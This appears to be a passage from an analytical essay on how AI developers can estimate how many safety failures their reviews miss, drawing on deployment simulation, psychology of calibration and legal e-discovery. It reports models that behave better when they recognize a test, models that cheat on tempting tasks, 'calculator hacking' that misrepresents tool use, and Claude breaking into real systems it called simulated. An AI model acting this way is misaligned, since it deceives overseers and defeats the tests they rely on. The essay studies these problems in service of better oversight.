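Taking test prompts from real conversations may be the best way to make them resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information, and has the new model write the next answer. The company uses the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release, and can check the forecast once the model is released.

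One study tested a method for forecasting how often a new model would misbehave, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

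The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test software and the real product. Over a billion conversations, a developer relying on the forecast would have expected 17,000 cases, when there would actually have been 352,000.

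Replaying a million old conversations would probably miss a failure as rare as one in ten million. Replaying them also can't show what users will do with abilities that the old model lacked.

### When the model recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it misbehaves at rate *p* in real use, recognizes a share *w* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The rate in tests is then

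(1 − *w*) × *p*

Suppose a model misbehaves one time in 100, except when it recognizes that it is being tested, when it always behaves well. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, it will misbehave in one test in 10,000 on average and have about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it recognized none of them, it would almost certainly fail at least one. If it recognizes every test, clean results cannot show how it behaves in real use, no matter how many there are.

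Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from OpenAI's conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones, which is a strong argument for testing models with replayed conversations.

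A model that can recognize tests when asked may not notice them unprompted or act differently when it does. Only 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from two groups of alignment tests included reasoning in which GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was being tested. Test results would understate misbehavior by about a quarter if *w* were 27 percent, and by a factor of 100 if it were 99 percent. The true value of *w* could be anywhere in that range or below it, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, or mention the test and still behave as it otherwise would.

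Experiments on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on open-weight models, and another in which such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by altering its internal activity, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave.

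Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 might have recognized the test even without the line, so its cheating rate in real use could differ from both figures.

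A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in a simulation matters. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude described its surroundings as simulated before breaking into real systems. So a developer can't correct for this effect by assuming that every test result makes the model look better than it is.

Some evaluators have responded by withholding conclusions. Anthropic said it left out the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

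Anthropic now also checks its models' internal activity for signs that they recognize a test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company linked this awareness to a specific choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that many of the results may be distorted but cannot adjust them.

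## Calibrating reviewers and reporting what they may have missed

Most reviewers in studies of AI oversight never had to estimate how much they had missed. A company could ask its reviewers for that estimate, as long as it words the question so that someone can check the answer later.

### Estimates that can turn out wrong

Reviewers of a finite set of transcripts can estimate the total number of failures and give a range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing it. Such a range can be scored, unlike the statement "we are fairly confident that we found most of the failures", because "fairly confident" and "most" have no fixed meaning. In the running example, reviewers who confirmed 160 failures might put the total between 170 and 250. The estimate from the elusion test was 559, with an interval from 307 to 1,027, so the reviewers' whole range would be too low.

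A wide enough range will always contain the answer, so a good scoring rule also has to reward narrow ranges. A common rule for 90 percent ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which it misses the answer, and lower scores are better. If there are 559 failures, the range from 170 to 250 scores 80 + 20 × 309 = 6,260, while a range from 170 to 700 scores 530.

A red team faces an endless set of prompts, so it has no clear total to estimate. It can forecast an event instead, such as a 10 percent chance that a second team, working for 100 hours, will find a serious failure that is not on the first team's list. The company has to decide in advance what counts as serious and new, and the people who apply those definitions shouldn't know the forecast. The Brier score for a forecast is

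(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the second team finds a serious new failure, the 10 percent forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it finds none, the forecast scores 0.01. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Reviewers get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 30 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 10 percent. The rules of the sandbagging contest, by contrast, gave auditors a reason to exaggerate their suspicions. Their first-round probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.63, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent for every model, though the exaggeration probably explains part of the gap.

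A single forecast provides little evidence about calibration. Suppose reviewers give a 10 percent chance of a serious new failure in each of 20 reviews, and second teams then find such a failure in at least five of them. Well-calibrated reviewers would have only a 4 percent chance of a result that bad. But if the true rate were 30 percent, second teams would still find failures in fewer than five reviews about a quarter of the time, so even 20 reviews might not expose considerable overconfidence.

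The company also has to choose at random which reviews to repeat. If it repeats only the ones that worry it, second teams will find more than they would after a typical review. A second team that shares the first team's blind spot will find nothing new, which will make the forecasts look better than they were.

### Reasons, unknowns and feedback

Psychologists have tried several ways to make people's confidence more accurate. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions normally and ten others after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

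Overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Most of that drop came from better answers, since accuracy rose by 4 points and confidence fell by 2.3. The Brier score improved from 0.246, hardly better than always answering 50 percent, to 0.209.

In a second experiment, volunteers chose an answer and then were asked to write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only the group asked only for a reason against its answer became significantly better calibrated. Many people found this difficult, and 11 of the 66 in that group wrote only or mostly reasons in favor.

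In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked participants to write down two pieces of missing information that would have helped them choose, and then to state their confidence. In one experiment, this reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people were normally too sure, and made no significant difference on the others. That is an advantage over telling everyone to be less confident, which would make well-calibrated people underconfident.

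| What people did | Study | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed all reasons for and against both answers | Koriat and colleagues | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Gave one reason against their answer | Koriat and colleagues | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Gave one reason for and one against | Koriat and colleagues | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Gave one reason for their answer | Koriat and colleagues | 9.8 | 9.4 |
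| Listed two unknowns (four possible answers) | Walters and colleagues | 23.5 | 15.5 |
| Listed two unknowns (two possible answers) | Walters and colleagues | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Walters and colleagues point out that their prompt works only for gaps that people can recognize once they think about them. It might remind a red team that nobody tested the model in Polish, but it can't help the team identify a type of failure that none of its members could imagine.

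The volunteers in these experiments answered trivia questions, and professionals' judgments of their own work may be harder to correct. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers estimated their chances of achieving their goals in real cases. Some first listed reasons they might fall short, but this did not improve their calibration.

Feedback can also reduce overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues describe a study in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback. But the improvement didn't carry over to questions with different content, so training on trivia would probably do little for people who review AI transcripts.

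Reviewers of AI transcripts seldom learn promptly what they missed. Regularly planting failures could let them find out within hours, as the airport software does for baggage screeners. None of these calibration experiments used planted failures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Reviewers may also wrongly expect to catch natural failures at the same rate as planted ones. In several experiments, feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets, so it could lower recall while improving calibration.

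### Showing people their recall

A company could also measure its reviewers' recall and tell them the result. In *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction*, Hoenkamp and van Vugt (2001) tested how people respond to such figures. Thirty-two people each did 24 search tasks with a simulated search engine that always returned ten documents. For some tasks, it also displayed a pie chart of the share of all relevant documents it had supposedly found. The researchers made up these figures, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

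The charts changed some of the participants' ratings. When the results didn't meet their needs, participants who saw a low recall figure rated their satisfaction differently from those who saw a higher one. When the task was to find every relevant document and the results seemed good enough, satisfaction with the documents averaged 9.9 on an 11-point scale when the recall figure was high and 9.0 when it was low. But the figures had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to continue searching. That depended mainly on whether they had what they needed. They wanted to continue in 84 percent of tasks when they still needed more, and in 29 percent when they had enough.

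This suggests that reviewers who learn that their recall is 30 percent may be less pleased with the review but still consider it finished. The evidence is weak because participants answered a yes-or-no question about continuing and didn't have to do any more work. Most were acquaintances of one of the researchers, and none had anything at stake. The lawyers in the STAIRS study, who had set themselves a minimum of 75 percent, might well have continued if someone had told them their recall was 20 percent.

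Before a review starts, a company can commit to running another round if the estimated recall is below some level, say 60 percent. That way, the decision doesn't depend on how reviewers react to the estimate.

### What lawyers have to show each other

In a lawsuit, the side that searches its own files may prefer not to find damaging documents, and the other side can't see what it rejected. Grossman and Cormack published a model procedure for checking such searches, adapted from a 2018 court order in an antitrust case about chicken. The procedure draws a random sample from each group of documents, including the ones the reviewers accepted. The samples are mixed together, and a lawyer who knows the case grades each document without knowing which group it came from.

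Here is how the calculation works, with the procedure's sample sizes and invented results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted them | 10,000 | 400 | 300 | 7,500 |
| Reviewers rejected them | 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Software excluded them | 200,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 7,500 / 9,500, or 79 percent. Chance variation in the last sample alone could put it between about 72 and 84 percent.

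The searching side gives the other side its recall estimate, the grade for each sampled document, and copies of the relevant sampled documents it had not already handed over, except those that lawyers may keep confidential. The two sides then discuss whether the search is complete enough, and go to the judge if they can't agree. Grossman and Cormack consider an estimate of 70 to 80 percent consistent with an adequate review, but they don't want the decision to rest on that number alone. It also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or mostly repeat what the other side already has, so a search can fail despite high recall or pass with somewhat lower recall.

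They also suggested a stronger test, which they said nobody had yet used. Two independent teams would grade the sample. One team's grades would serve as the standard, and both the other team and the original review would be scored against them. If the original review did at least as well as the second team, it was about as good as a careful human review. This would be useful for AI transcripts, where competent people often disagree about what counts as a failure.

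American merger regulators ask for similar information. The FTC's *Model Second Request* (2024), a template for demanding documents from merging companies, requires companies that use technology-assisted review to hand over all their statistical analyses of recall, precision and validation. For keyword searches, the same section asks only for the search terms, even though such searches produced the 20 percent recall in the STAIRS study. The Justice Department's version also lets officials examine samples of documents that the software rejected, according to *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues New Model Second Request*, a post by KLDiscovery, which sells document-review services.

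Courts have sometimes questioned searches by people as well. Scheindlin (2012), in *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, ruled on a request for government records about a program that checked arrested people's fingerprints against immigration records. Hundreds of employees had spent thousands of hours searching. Scheindlin mainly criticized three agencies for not properly reporting which search terms they used or how they combined them. The government asked why it couldn't trust office workers to search their own files. Scheindlin answered that designing thorough searches was not part of their daily work, and that a court could not simply take the agencies' word that the searches were thorough. The New York Law Journal (2012) reports that the judge ordered the agencies to search again.

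The FBI had done most of its search by hand. In a footnote, Scheindlin wrote that it "would have been wise" to test whether this manual review was finding all the relevant records. But she accepted in another footnote that the search would have been adequate if employees had looked through every message and file. The TREC reviewers showed that reading everything doesn't guarantee high recall.

The ruling also shows that courts judge the method more than the result. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found only two documents, both of little relevance, but Scheindlin accepted its search because the office had listed its search terms and asked every lawyer on its staff. Courts also don't expect perfection. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes a 2014 opinion noting that both human and computer-assisted review fall well short of finding everything the parties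 might want.

### What AI developers disclose

An AI company usually has no opponent with a right to inspect samples of what its reviewers rejected, but its reports may still contain some of the information needed to estimate how many failures they missed. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the rate at which monitoring found certain misbehavior, and its August risk report lists reasons why its tests might miss misalignment. Readers can't tell from the rate or the list how many failures Anthropic thinks it missed.

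Verbal claims are also hard to test. When METR questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the disputed claim was that a model was "very unlikely" to be able to hide dangerous goals. If Anthropic had given a probability, METR could have given its own, and later evidence could have favored one or the other. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior after release are closer to claims that others can score. Its forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong, and readers could see by how much because the company had stated a number.

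European rules push companies toward better testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes one of the code's appendices, which requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out what a model can do and for minimizing deception by the model during tests. Such methods should reduce the number of missed problems, but they don't show how many remain.

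The code does ask for numerical forecasts on another subject. Companies have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Regulators could ask for estimates of missed failures in the same form.

### What a useful report would contain

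A company in the running example could report its review like this:

| Item | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Failures found | 160 confirmed failures, from 200 flags among 100,000 transcripts |
| Estimated total | 559, with a 95 percent interval from 307 to 1,027 |
| Estimated recall | 29 percent, with an interval from 16 to 52 percent |
| Method | Judges read 1,500 random unflagged transcripts, mixed with flagged ones, without knowing which were which |
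| Main assumption | The judges recognized every failure. If they recognized only half, recall was about 17 percent |
| What the estimate leaves out | Prompts that nobody sent, and actions that the transcripts did not record |
| Forecast | A 40 percent chance that a second team will find a serious new failure in 100 hours |

It should also give results by severity. Suppose that 10 of the 160 confirmed failures were serious, and that all six failures in the judges' sample were minor:

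| Severity | Found | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 150 | 399 (147 to 867) | 27% (15 to 51%) |
| Serious | 10 | None in the sample, but up to 199 possible | At least 5% |

The overall recall of 29 percent is based almost entirely on minor failures. The sample can't show whether the review caught every serious failure or missed 19 out of every 20.

One objection to publishing such estimates is that they create false precision. Readers may remember "29 percent" and forget the assumptions behind it, whose uncertainty the interval doesn't include. People can also start using a number out of habit, as lawyers did with the sample of 2,399 documents. Grossman and Cormack complain that lawyers treat 70 or 75 percent recall as proof of an adequate search without asking how it was measured. Companies could also choose whichever method makes their recall look highest.

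These are good reasons to publish the method and a range of results under different assumptions, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, because readers will form an impression anyway. Someone who reads that reviewers examined 100,000 transcripts and confirmed 160 failures may well assume there were few others. An estimate of 559 would correct that impression even if the true number were 400 or 900. A published estimate also gives outsiders something to check, and a company that had to choose its method before seeing the results would find it harder to pick one that made it look good.

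The objection is stronger for alignment audits, where nobody knows how many hidden flaws a model has or how closely they resemble planted ones. An estimated total would then depend almost entirely on its assumptions. An auditor could instead report how many planted flaws the audit caught, how subtle they were, and the probability that a second team would find something serious.
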